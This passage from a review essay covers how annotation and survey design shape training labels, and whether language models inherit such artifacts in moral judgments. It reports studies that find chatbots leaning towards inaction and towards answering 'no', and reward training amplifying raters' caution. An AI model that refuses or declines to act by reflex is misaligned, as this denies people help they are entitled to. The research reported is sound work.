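People used both labels least often in layout A. Some may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the two labels side by side may have led them to distinguish the labels more sharply. Kern and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and wrote that they should have included a version of layout A with the boxes in reverse order. People again chose the hate speech label more often when they judged it first, but only by 1.4 points (B against C) and 1.7 points (D against E), compared with 7.3 points in the earlier study.

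### Why accuracy barely changed

The layouts changed the labels more than they changed the models' accuracy, which varied by only three points for offensive language and about two for hate speech. The models also predicted answers from the layout they were trained on no better than answers from the others, though one might expect them to do better if they had learned that layout's quirks.

Training a model on the same layout it is tested on does not improve its accuracy on most tweets, because accuracy depends only on whether the model picks the more common answer. Suppose 40% of people call a tweet hate speech in one layout and 47% do in another. A model trained on either layout will predict "not hate speech", even if it has learned its own layout's percentage exactly. Both models therefore match 60% of the answers from the first layout and 53% from the second. Training on the matching layout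 would help only if the change in layout moved the percentage across 50%, say from 47% to 54%.

In the example, the score depends on the source of the test answers, not the source of the training answers. Kern and colleagues found something similar. The layout of the test answers made a striking difference to the models' scores for ranking the tweets, and the layout of the training answers made a smaller one. The same model can therefore look better or worse depending on the layout used to collect a benchmark's answers.

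Kern and colleagues also compared the models' predictions with each other, which is more informative. They used a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On offensive language, the models trained on layouts B to E agreed closely with one another (0.86 to 0.90) but less closely with the model trained on layout A (0.68 to 0.75). If the models labeled tweets offensive about as often as the annotators did, any two of the models from B to E would have disagreed on 5% to 7% of tweets, and the model from layout A would have disagreed with each of them on 12% to 16%.

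Chance differences between annotators would affect every pair of models, so they can't easily explain why layout A stands out. Its difference from the others is the experiment's best evidence that a layout changed what a model learned. The evidence on hate speech is weaker, because agreement was between 0.75 and 0.84 for all pairs and no layout stood out. Some of that disagreement would have appeared even between models trained on the same layout, because different people supplied the answers.

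Fatigue may also have influenced the results. People in layouts D and E went through all their tweets twice. Models had more trouble predicting the offensive language answers in D, where that question came second, than in E, where it came first. Kern and colleagues suspect that the second pass bored people, but had not tested this.

### The same tweets with language models as annotators

Developers now often have language models label their data. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4. They varied whether a model labeled hate speech and offensive language together or separately, whether it labeled one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. They tested 12 designs and ran each one three times.

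The models were consistent when nothing changed between runs, with a median agreement of 0.91 on a scale like the one above. When the design changed, the median fell to 0.76. Reiter and colleagues also compared the models with the people in the 2023 experiment. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across the five human layouts, and 5.1 across the six machine designs that did not ask for confidence. For offensive language, the figures were 3.3 and 4.6. The human and machine designs differed, so the comparison is only rough.

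The artifacts also differed in direction. Asking both questions together lowered people's use of the offensive language label by 6.0 points but raised the models' use of it by 2.7. Showing six tweets at a time raised hate speech labels in three models and lowered them in four. It is therefore hard to predict how a layout will affect a language model from how it affects people or other models.

Reiter and colleagues did not train a model on these labels, but they name doing so as the next step. Their results show that the labels depend on the design, but not how much of that dependence a model trained on them would pick up.

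### Asking about facts or about violations

The second experiment from 2023 changed the question itself. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each rule banned anything with at least one of three features. For example, a meal broke the policy if it was high in sugar, contained a lot of fried food or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.

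For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments and had people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judge them in two ways. Some people saw no rule and only said whether each of the three features was present. If a person marked any feature, the researchers counted the item as a violation. Other people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Every item got 20 answers of each kind.

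Under all four rules, the answers about features implied more violations than the answers collected the other way, though the two methods should give the same result because each rule depends only on the features. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets.

Some of the gap could arise because errors add up across features. If people wrongly mark each of three features 5% of the time, an item with none of them has a 1 − 0.95³ = 14% chance of counting as a violation, compared with 5% if people make mistakes at the same rate on one direct question. This can't explain the whole gap, because people who knew the rule were also less likely to mark 11 of the 12 individual features.

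Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- People who saw only the features might have lacked context, since a skirt that is short for an office may not be short for a party. A third group judged the features after learning what the judgment was for, such as whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". Their answers still differed significantly from the direct judgments.
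- People who had just said that a meal was allowed might have avoided marking a feature that would contradict them. The researchers therefore compared judgments made before people assessed the features with judgments made afterwards, and found no significant difference.
- The word "violation" might have made people cautious. Asking about "compliance" instead made no significant difference either.

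The checks on order and on "compliance" used only a subsample of the data, so they could have missed small effects. The main comparison also provides weaker evidence than a randomised one, because the researchers released the tasks for each group in successive batches. They did find that differences in recorded demographics could not account for the gap.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. Wrongly calling a dog large only misdescribes it, but wrongly saying it breaks the rules could lead to its owner losing their home. If they are right, people were answering two different questions, much as they did when judging either a robot or the engineers who programmed it, and neither set of answers is distorted.

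### Harsher models

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of answers and tested them on new items, using people's direct judgments as the correct answers. Models trained on the answers about features were less accurate under all four rules, and more often labeled an item a violation when people had judged that it wasn't. For comments, the difference in accuracy was not significant on every statistical test.

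The loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20% to 40% random errors to the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, asking people directly about violations improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with only 2.1% from switching to a larger model.

The comparison with random errors shows the size of the loss but not the direction of the mistakes. Random errors in training labels make a model wrong in both directions, whereas these models erred towards finding violations, so their mistakes would harm the people they judged. Collecting more answers about features would not remove that tendency.

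In this experiment, models did clearly better when their training and test answers came from the same question, whereas Kern and colleagues found no advantage for models tested on the layout they were trained on. The size of the shift probably explains much of the difference, because a gap of 15 to 20 points moves many more items across the 50% line than a gap of a few points. Under the meal policy, the two groups gave significantly different answers on 38% of all items and 63% of contested items.

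The result also depends on which answers the researchers treated as correct. They used the direct judgments because the models were supposed to apply a rule as people would. If the models had been supposed to describe meals, the answers about features would have been the better standard.

### The same annotators before and after practice

An annotator's experience can also change the labels, even when the screen and the question stay the same. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people identify manipulation in invented conversations aimed at teenagers, choosing from 20 techniques such as flattery. Each person labelled 30 conversations, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again.

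The total number of labels hardly changed between the two rounds (1,821 and 1,816), but on average only 65% of a technique's original labels survived. Annotators often replaced a vague label with a more specific one.

Markiewicz and colleagues used each round to teach a current language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, by putting labelled examples in its prompt. Its score on the conversations from the middle two weeks was the number of techniques that both the model and the annotators named, divided by the number that either named.

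| Examples in the prompt | Labels from before practice | Labels from after practice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.452 | 0.453 |
| 10 | 0.487 | 0.496 |
| 30 | 0.521 | 0.536 |

Fine-tuning a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a similarly small gain (0.268 to 0.275). The differences were indistinguishable from noise when the researchers accepted labels chosen by only two of the five annotators instead of requiring a majority.

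Markiewicz and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the annotators had become more competent. But the same annotators also produced the test labels, after a session in which the researchers answered their questions about the task. The first round took place before that session and the last round after it, so the later labels may have matched the test better because the annotators had settled into shared habits, whether or not those habits were right. The experiment does show that a current model can pick up a difference between two rounds of labels from as few as 30 examples.

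### People who know they are training an AI

Respondents may also answer differently if they know what their answers are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. People often reject offers they consider unfair, even though someone who cared only about money should accept any offer.

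The researchers had 213 people accept or reject offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. About half learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the others did, giving up money to teach the AI to be fair. They might have been trying to get better offers for themselves later, so a second experiment with 335 people added a group training an AI that only others would meet. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those who would meet the AI themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than people who were not training an AI.

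Participants in these experiments gave up little money by insisting on fairness. They received only 5% of one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an unfair offer cost them at most 15 cents. The people training an AI also saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder, and the others did not, so some of the effect could come from feeling watched.

In five experiments reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, although they knew their choices would no longer train anything. Treiman and colleagues concluded that rejecting them had become a habit. If so, workers who often label data for AI companies may carry such habits into ordinary surveys.

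The participants' motive is less clear. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), Kool cautioned that they may not have felt a strong duty to make AI more ethical. The experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

A later study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports this reading. Some participants were training an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. Accepting low offers would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they were following intuition rather than planning ahead.

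Whether this change in behaviour is an artifact depends on what the data is for. A developer who wants to predict how people bargain will be misled by data from people who know they are training an AI. But the same data may be better than data from people playing only for money if the developer wants to know how people think an AI should behave.

### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

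In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately use the influence of survey design, which the experiments so far treat as a problem or a curiosity. Their participants compared short drives by a vehicle on a grid, where each move loses a point, each coin earns one and reaching the goal earns 50.

When people compare two drives, "better" can mean that one has collected more points so far or that it made smarter moves towards the goal. A method that learns from these comparisons has to assume one meaning, and it will infer the wrong values if people use the other.

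Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to use the assumed meaning: showing them the relevant score for each drive, training them to apply the meaning, and rewording the question. The first two brought people's answers close to whichever meaning the researchers had chosen. Rewording also helped, but its effect was significant only for some meanings in some settings. In a follow-up where people had to apply their training to a new task, the training failed for one of the meanings, perhaps because participants were tired.

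On the grid, the researchers know what each coin and each move is worth, so they can check whether people's answers lead a model to the right values. Nobody has a list of the right values for moral dilemmas. If a developer trained respondents to weigh lives by adding up points, their answers would fit a random utility model better. But this would not show that the model had come closer to what respondents believe, because those who reject adding up lives would have learned to answer as if they accepted it.

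### What carries over to moral dilemmas

The tweet experiment is the closest to the Moral Machine in that it varied only the presentation. Its largest gaps between layouts were about seven percentage points, which would be enough to reverse only the Moral Machine's weakest preferences. However, there is no particular reason to expect a gap of the same size with pictures of car crashes.

The results on facts and violations apply most directly to labelled text. A developer might ask annotators whether an act broke a promise or hurt somebody, and then infer that such acts are wrong. People would probably condemn fewer of these acts if asked directly whether they were wrong. They gave the benefit of the doubt even under invented rules that allowed no exceptions, and most moral rules allow some.

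The bargaining results are harder to transfer, because turning down 15 cents is not much like choosing who dies. If people knew that real cars would learn from their answers, they might favour either equal treatment or children more strongly. Treiman and colleagues suggested kidney allocation as a setting for future tests.

A direct test would be to randomly assign people to different versions of a trolley-style survey and train a model on the answers to each, but this may not have been done yet. Bigman and Gray randomly gave people either two or three possible answers to questions about self-driving cars, but they did not train a model. Any model that predicts the most common answer would have learned to save women if trained on the two-answer version, and to treat men and women equally if trained on the three-answer version.

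The kidney survey by McElfresh and colleagues comes closer. In their larger study, one group had to choose a patient and another could flip a coin, and the researchers fitted models to the answers. They aimed to find out which account of indecision fits people best, not whether the two versions would lead to different decisions.

Their smaller study suggests roughly how far apart two models could be. The next table treats the study's 15 comparisons as one and converts the votes into the score lead that the more popular patient would have in a Bradley-Terry model.

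| Answers used for fitting | Votes for the more and less popular patient | Score lead |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 751 and 149 | 1.62 |
| Coin flips allowed, each counted as half a vote for both | 718.5 and 211.5 | 1.22 |
| Coin flips allowed, then discarded | 581 and 74 | 2.06 |

The same patient scores higher in every row, so the three models would produce the same choice between these two, but their results could differ once another factor was added. Suppose the less popular patient had also waited much longer, and this added 1.4 to their score. The more popular patient would still get the kidney under the first and third models, but not under the second.

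Some kidney surveys already contain the data for this kind of comparison. For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), 289 people chose between the two patients in each of the 28 possible pairs of eight profiles, and half of them saw each pair in reverse order. The researchers did this to cancel out any effect of position, but someone could also use the split to fit one model to each order and compare the two models' decisions.

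Asking for reasons may matter more for moral dilemmas than it did for dress codes. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews about kidney allocation in which two participants, when asked for their reasons, changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. Others said they needed more information, and they might have filled that gap differently on another occasion. Balagopalan's participants had a rule that named the relevant features, whereas people deciding who should get a kidney have to work out what is relevant.

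An experiment on trolley-style dilemmas would also need a comparison that the tweet study lacked. The researchers would have to train one model on answers to each version of the survey, plus another on answers from a second random group given the original version. Comparing the two models trained on the original version would show how much disagreement comes from asking different people, and only disagreement beyond that could count as an effect of the survey's design.

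## Do language models trained on human preferences inherit these artifacts?

The human judgments used to train most chatbots are ratings of the chatbots' replies, not answers to trolley dilemmas. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict those ratings, then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

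Suppose the rating instructions lead people to rate cautious replies slightly too highly. The reward model then gives cautious replies high scores, and the language model trained against it becomes more cautious, even on questions that nobody rated. How serious this is depends partly on whether the ratings reflect stable views.

### Different scores from the same rater

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two sets of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, Prolific workers scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful a prompt was.

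Few datasets ask a person to rate the same item twice, so the researchers searched for near-repeats. They turned each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They set the cut-off for near-repeats at 0.9 for PRISM but lowered it to 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated an identical prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores.

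| Dataset | Pairs compared | Inconsistent pairs | Inconsistent share for the median rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The two PRISM percentages are far apart, either because the more consistent raters supplied many more of the pairs or because the median leaves out people who had no inconsistent pair. The 19.9% figure better describes the data as a whole.

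The PluriHarms comparisons come from 100 people but only seven pairs of prompts. In four pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so the scores should have differed somewhat. The other three pairs each expressed the same meaning in different words, yet the two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of those comparisons and by more than 30 in 16.7%.

One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a reworded version about maximising the reactor's power output. Someone who knows little about reactors might take the second version for an ordinary engineering question. There were only three equivalent pairs, so one misleading phrase could account for much of the 16.7%.

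PRISM allows a stricter test, because some people scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which those scores differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them by likely cause. They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, because the content gave people nothing to have a view about. For example, one person scored a chatbot's friendly answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 (32%) looked like preferences formed on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Most of the rest looked like misreadings.

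The 57% is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all PRISM ratings. It rests on the researchers' reading of the content, since nobody asked the raters what they were thinking. PRISM showed replies from several models side by side at the start of a conversation, so the greeting might have scored 100 next to worse replies and 10 next to better ones. In that case the rater did have a view, but it was a comparison, which a single score can't express. The researchers classed all the inconsistent scores for routine content as non-attitudes, but most of those for value-laden content as preferences formed on the spot, so unsettled views may be a bigger problem than missing ones for moral questions.

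### What changes when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated prompts as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by 13.2 points on average. For 18.6% of the prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

The researchers conclude that inconsistency pushes ratings in a permissive direction rather than adding symmetric noise. However, ordinary carelessness could do the same. Random scores between 0 and 100 average 50, so if careful people give a prompt 80, someone who answers at random half of the time will average 65. The scale could also be responsible. A person who scores every prompt between 90 and 100 can never give two scores 15 points apart, while someone who finds most prompts moderately harmful has room to vary that much.

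If raters are inconsistent because they are careless, removing them brings the labels closer to what people think. But if the scale causes the inconsistency, filtering removes people with lenient views, and many of the flipped verdicts result from losing their votes. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings and leave open whether filtering would improve one.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain all the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks. They accept that a statistical model with a separate error rate for each rater may account for someone who prefers one reply in 75% of contexts, since that is a weak preference. But such a model wouldn't distinguish raters who have no view from raters whose view depends on the wording, and the two need different remedies. A developer should discard or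 downweight the answers of people with no view, but should improve the question if the wording is at fault.

Repeating every item would be expensive, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset, although nobody knows how small it could be. They concede that the problem may be less common in other datasets and may have little effect on finished models. Developers may also rely less on human ratings as they train more on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that human judgments remain central to safety training.

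### Order and labels in language models

Language models' answers to moral questions can also shift with order, labels and wording. A model may have learned such a shift from people, through their ratings or the text it was trained on. Or the shift may come from the model itself or the test prompt, with no human counterpart.

Models' sensitivity to option labels is probably a prompt effect. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments cannot be upheld.

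Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether a model's choices fit any ranking of moral wrongs. A ranking must be transitive, so a model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C must also judge A worse than C. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, read pairs of short descriptions and chose the morally worse act. The acts violated seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and not causing physical harm. They used six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

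In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely choices fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. Coin tosses for the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking only 7! / 2²¹ = 0.24% of the time, so the choices clearly had some structure. But the models rarely followed a ranking firmly. They gave every choice it required a probability of at least 90% in only 8 sets.

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. Even a swap between two adjacent violations among the seven counts as a change, but some changes were much larger. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second-least bad.

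When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders and all six levels of severity, four of the five models produced nearly the same ranking. Physical harm ranked worst and disloyalty least bad, as they did for most people in an earlier study. Wasson and colleagues call this agreement an artifact of averaging. Averaging over the two orders is reasonable if order biases the answers equally in both directions, as it does for people who always click left. Averaging over severity is harder to defend because it combines answers about different acts. The published average does both, so it doesn't show which produced the common ranking.

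Average effects in the Moral Machine were similar whichever side an outcome was on. If that is typical of human answers, models could have learned little sensitivity to order from them, so the models' sensitivity probably comes from the models themselves or from the method of reading their answers. Wasson and colleagues measured the probabilities of each answer's first word without letting the models reason first, so the result may not hold for models that do.

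Sensitivity to the number of options has a clearer parallel in people. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, wrote 1,079 dilemmas with the help of GPT-4o, each with six possible actions expressing different moral values. GPT-4o rarely chose the action based on sanctity when it had several options, but agreed with it comparatively often when asked about it alone. People's answers also changed when Bigman and Gray added an option to treat everyone equally. The shift alone therefore doesn't show whether a model copied it from people or developed it independently.

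### Saying "no" and doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people and models directly. Dolan (2025) describes the four experiments in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. The first gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against a greater benefit, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break the rule.

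In later experiments, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The gap between equivalent "yes" and "no" versions of everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

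The preference for inaction could be an exaggerated version of a human one, because people often judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. The preference for "no" is harder to explain this way, since people barely showed it.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, investigated what such a preference consists of, using 20 dilemmas, ten more recent models and 1.35 million answers. Huang asked whether a model approved of an act and, separately, whether it opposed it. Let p₊ be the chance that the model supports the act when support requires a "yes", and p₋ the chance when support requires a "no". Then

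bias = p₊ − p₋

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

A model that supports an act 20% of the time in the "yes" version and 90% in the "no" version has a bias of −0.70, towards "no". Its stance is 0.10, or slight support.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned off, had an average bias of −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no". Huang also tested prompts that listed "no" first, and attributed −0.70 of this bias to a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 to a preference for whichever answer came last. These estimates are less certain than most of Huang's because some of the planned comparisons were incomplete.

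When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, other models favored whichever answer affirmed what the question proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, showed a pull of 0.42 towards that answer, although its bias on the same test with "yes" and "no" was only −0.08. Reasoning reduced the size of Sonnet 4.5's bias to about −0.21 and Luna's pull to 0.22.

If the models had inherited a common human bias, they should lean the same way. Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards "no" and Luna towards affirming, which suggests that much of the bias comes from how each company built its model. But companies use different raters and instructions, so differences in the human data could also explain the opposite leanings.

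Removing the answer format eliminates much of the problem. When Huang let the models state a decision in their own words and had other models classify it, the models committed to one course of action in 97.5% of replies. These decisions also agreed closely with the models' ratings of the same acts on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87).

### Which part is really about inaction?

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tried to isolate the preference for inaction by writing two versions of each of 218 scenarios. In one scenario, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the model must say whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the model must say whether to stop the friend. Someone who wants the deer put down should answer "yes" and then "no".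 A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so its answers are consistent only in choosing not to intervene.

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
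| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

A model that answered by coin toss would choose inaction in both versions 25% of the time and action in both 25% of the time. The gap between the first two columns is therefore more informative than the first column alone. Seven of the eight models leaned towards inaction, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards action.

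But doing nothing always meant answering "no", so a model biased towards that word would get the same score as one that avoids acting. Huang's results show that this bias can be large. Repeating the test with free-text answers would help distinguish it from a tendency to avoid acting.

The rates in the table are for hard cases, which Lee and colleagues selected because they divided a panel of simulated philosophers. The models chose inaction in both versions for about 30% of these scenarios on average, compared with 17% of scenarios drawn at random from all 657.

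Within each family, the larger model was less likely to choose inaction in both versions. If the bias were simply copied from human data, a larger model should copy it at least as well as a smaller one, so this pattern favours limited ability as an explanation. Prompting models to consider moral principles before answering also reduced the bias, although some of the reduction came from models shifting towards action in both versions.

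### Before and after fine-tuning

In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version that developers had fine-tuned as a chatbot favored both inaction and answering "no". The pretrained version, which had only learned to predict text, did not. Neither did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million human answers from 160 psychology experiments.

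Centaur was trained on people's answers in 160 experiments but did not show these biases, which suggests that they come from chatbot training instead. However, few of those experiments may have involved moral dilemmas. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, says only that the biases "likely arise" in chatbot training. Some caution is reasonable, because a pretrained model may be poor at answering questions, and near-random answers can hide a bias.

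Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should. This would be an indirect form of inheritance. Raters might reward caution in a chatbot, and the model might then apply that caution to dilemmas the raters never saw, even if the raters would have chosen to act. However, chatbot training usually includes written example answers as well as ratings, and comparing the finished versions cannot show which caused the change.

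Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's sets of example instructions, repeating each combination three times. They measured 32 biases, including framing and a preference for the status quo. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data, and the same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fine-tuned.

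In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, the groups overlapped a good deal. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03, where 1 means perfect separation. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so what the study attributes to pretraining may partly come from these differences.

One of the 32 biases, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, shows how both studies could be right. Both pretrained models scored close to zero on it. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32. When the researchers swapped the two sets of instructions, most T5 versions stayed positive and most OLMo versions stayed negative. A bias can therefore appear only after fine-tuning and still take its direction from the pretrained model. Llama's preference for inaction may have developed in the same way,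 but Itzhak and colleagues did not test moral dilemmas, and they fine-tuned on example answers without a reward model.

### Trolley cases and the Moral Machine

*A moral Turing test* reports that language models, like people, sometimes reject the option with the greatest total benefit because of how a scenario presents the sacrifice, and that GPT-3.5 may do so even more than people. The models could plausibly have copied this pattern, because so much has been written about trolley cases. But pushing a man off a footbridge and throwing a switch are different acts, so a model that judges them differently has not necessarily picked up an artifact.

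In a more systematic comparison with the Moral Machine's human answers, Takemoto found that larger models come closer to the human averages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models also tend to have almost deterministic preferences where people's answers are more evenly divided. Human visitors spared the younger group in about three quarters of the age dilemmas, whereas a model might do so nearly every time. The model could have copied the direction of this preference from people, but not its strength. Training on a reward model is one possible cause of the added strength, because it can turn a narrow majority among raters into a near-certain reply.

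*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* tested 19 language models on 460 short scenarios, translated into 107 languages with Google Translate and shown with the two options in both orders. Few models matched human preferences well overall, though the models did about equally well in widely spoken languages and in those with little training data. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that a single model's preferences also vary with the prompt's language.

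The models in the 19-model study read two bullet points, while people looked at pictures. The models also had to complete a sentence about whom the car should save, because otherwise they often avoided a clear answer. The researchers dropped the word "swerving", to which the models reacted noticeably. Some of the mismatch between the models and people could come from these changes. If the models had absorbed the views of each language's speakers, their answers in each language should be closest to those of the countries where people speak it.

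An artifact can also enter through the benchmark. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) steers a model towards a country's values by combining its answers under four descriptions of people from that country. On Moral Machine dilemmas for 20 countries, this reduced the distance from human preferences by 10% to 24% for six of seven models. The method averages over both orders of the options, which cancels a model's tendency to favour one position. It does not correct the human targets, which include the preference for high-status characters that visitors showed in their clicks but not on the sliders. A model that favours executives over homeless people can therefore score better on this benchmark than one that treats them equally.

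### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Most of these studies observe a finished model, which limits what they can show about where a bias came from. The table lists changes researchers could make and the result each explanation predicts.

| Change | If the model copied the bias from people | If the bias comes from the model or the test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Give people the same test questions | People show the bias in the same direction | People may show no bias, or the opposite one |
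| Change the labels or order in the test, or allow free-text answers | The bias mostly remains | A bias caused by the prompt shrinks or reverses |
| Collect the training ratings with a different wording or layout, and retrain the same model | The bias changes with the ratings | The bias stays about the same |

Only the last of these changes tests inheritance directly. A model that is sensitive to labels in the way people are could have learned this from them, or the resemblance could be a coincidence. Kern and colleagues made this kind of change with small classifiers of offensive tweets. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that reward models trained under different rating instructions scored the same replies differently. The remaining step is to fine-tune a language model with each of these reward models and test the resulting models on the same moral dilemmas.

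That experiment would need free-text answers or a balanced set of question formats, because a test with only one yes-or-no question per dilemma could easily miss an inherited artifact as small as those from survey layouts. The largest gaps between layouts in the tweet study were about seven percentage points, whereas Sonnet 4.5's bias towards the word "no" shifted its answers by about 70.

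## Which changes to data collection does the survey literature support?

Survey researchers describe answering a question as four steps: understanding the question, recalling what is relevant, forming a judgment and matching it to one of the available answers. In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) introduce these ideas to AI researchers and add that people often satisfice, meaning they take shortcuts such as picking the first answer that seems good enough.

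Remedies have to match the artifact they are meant to fix. A clearer picture would help a Moral Machine visitor who mistook the executive icon for an ordinary man, because that mistake happens at the first step, understanding the question. It would not help a visitor who thought age was irrelevant but had no way to say so. That visitor got stuck at the last step, choosing an answer, and needed an extra answer option, which would not have helped the first visitor.

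### Several wordings instead of one

If a single wording might bias the answers, researchers can write two or more reasonable versions and give each respondent one at random. The gap between the groups shows how much the result depends on wording, as it did in the disease problem. Kern and colleagues used the same design to compare layouts.

Splitting the sample between wordings makes the estimate for each one less precise. With 1,000 people per wording and answers close to evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference between two wordings is about 4.4 percentage points. This loss of precision matters for a survey of ordinary size but is trivial for the Moral Machine, which had enough respondents to test ten wordings with over 200,000 people each.

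A gap between the answers to two wordings does not show which wording is right, or how people would answer other wordings. Researchers also need to store the version of the question with each answer, so that the wording does not become hidden context. American polling firms can join a scheme for disclosing wording, answer order and recruitment. Firms that joined have had better results than those that didn't, according to Eckman and colleagues, although careful firms may be more willing to join.

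### Shuffled order and position

Shuffling the questions and answers prevents any one order from affecting everyone, but Eckman and colleagues point out that it does not remove order effects. It is also incompatible with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next item to label based on what would most help the model.

When one dilemma influences answers to another but not the reverse, as Push influences Switch, a researcher can choose to analyze only each person's first answer. Doing this with the Moral Machine's data would discard most of it but still leave about 2.3 million answers.

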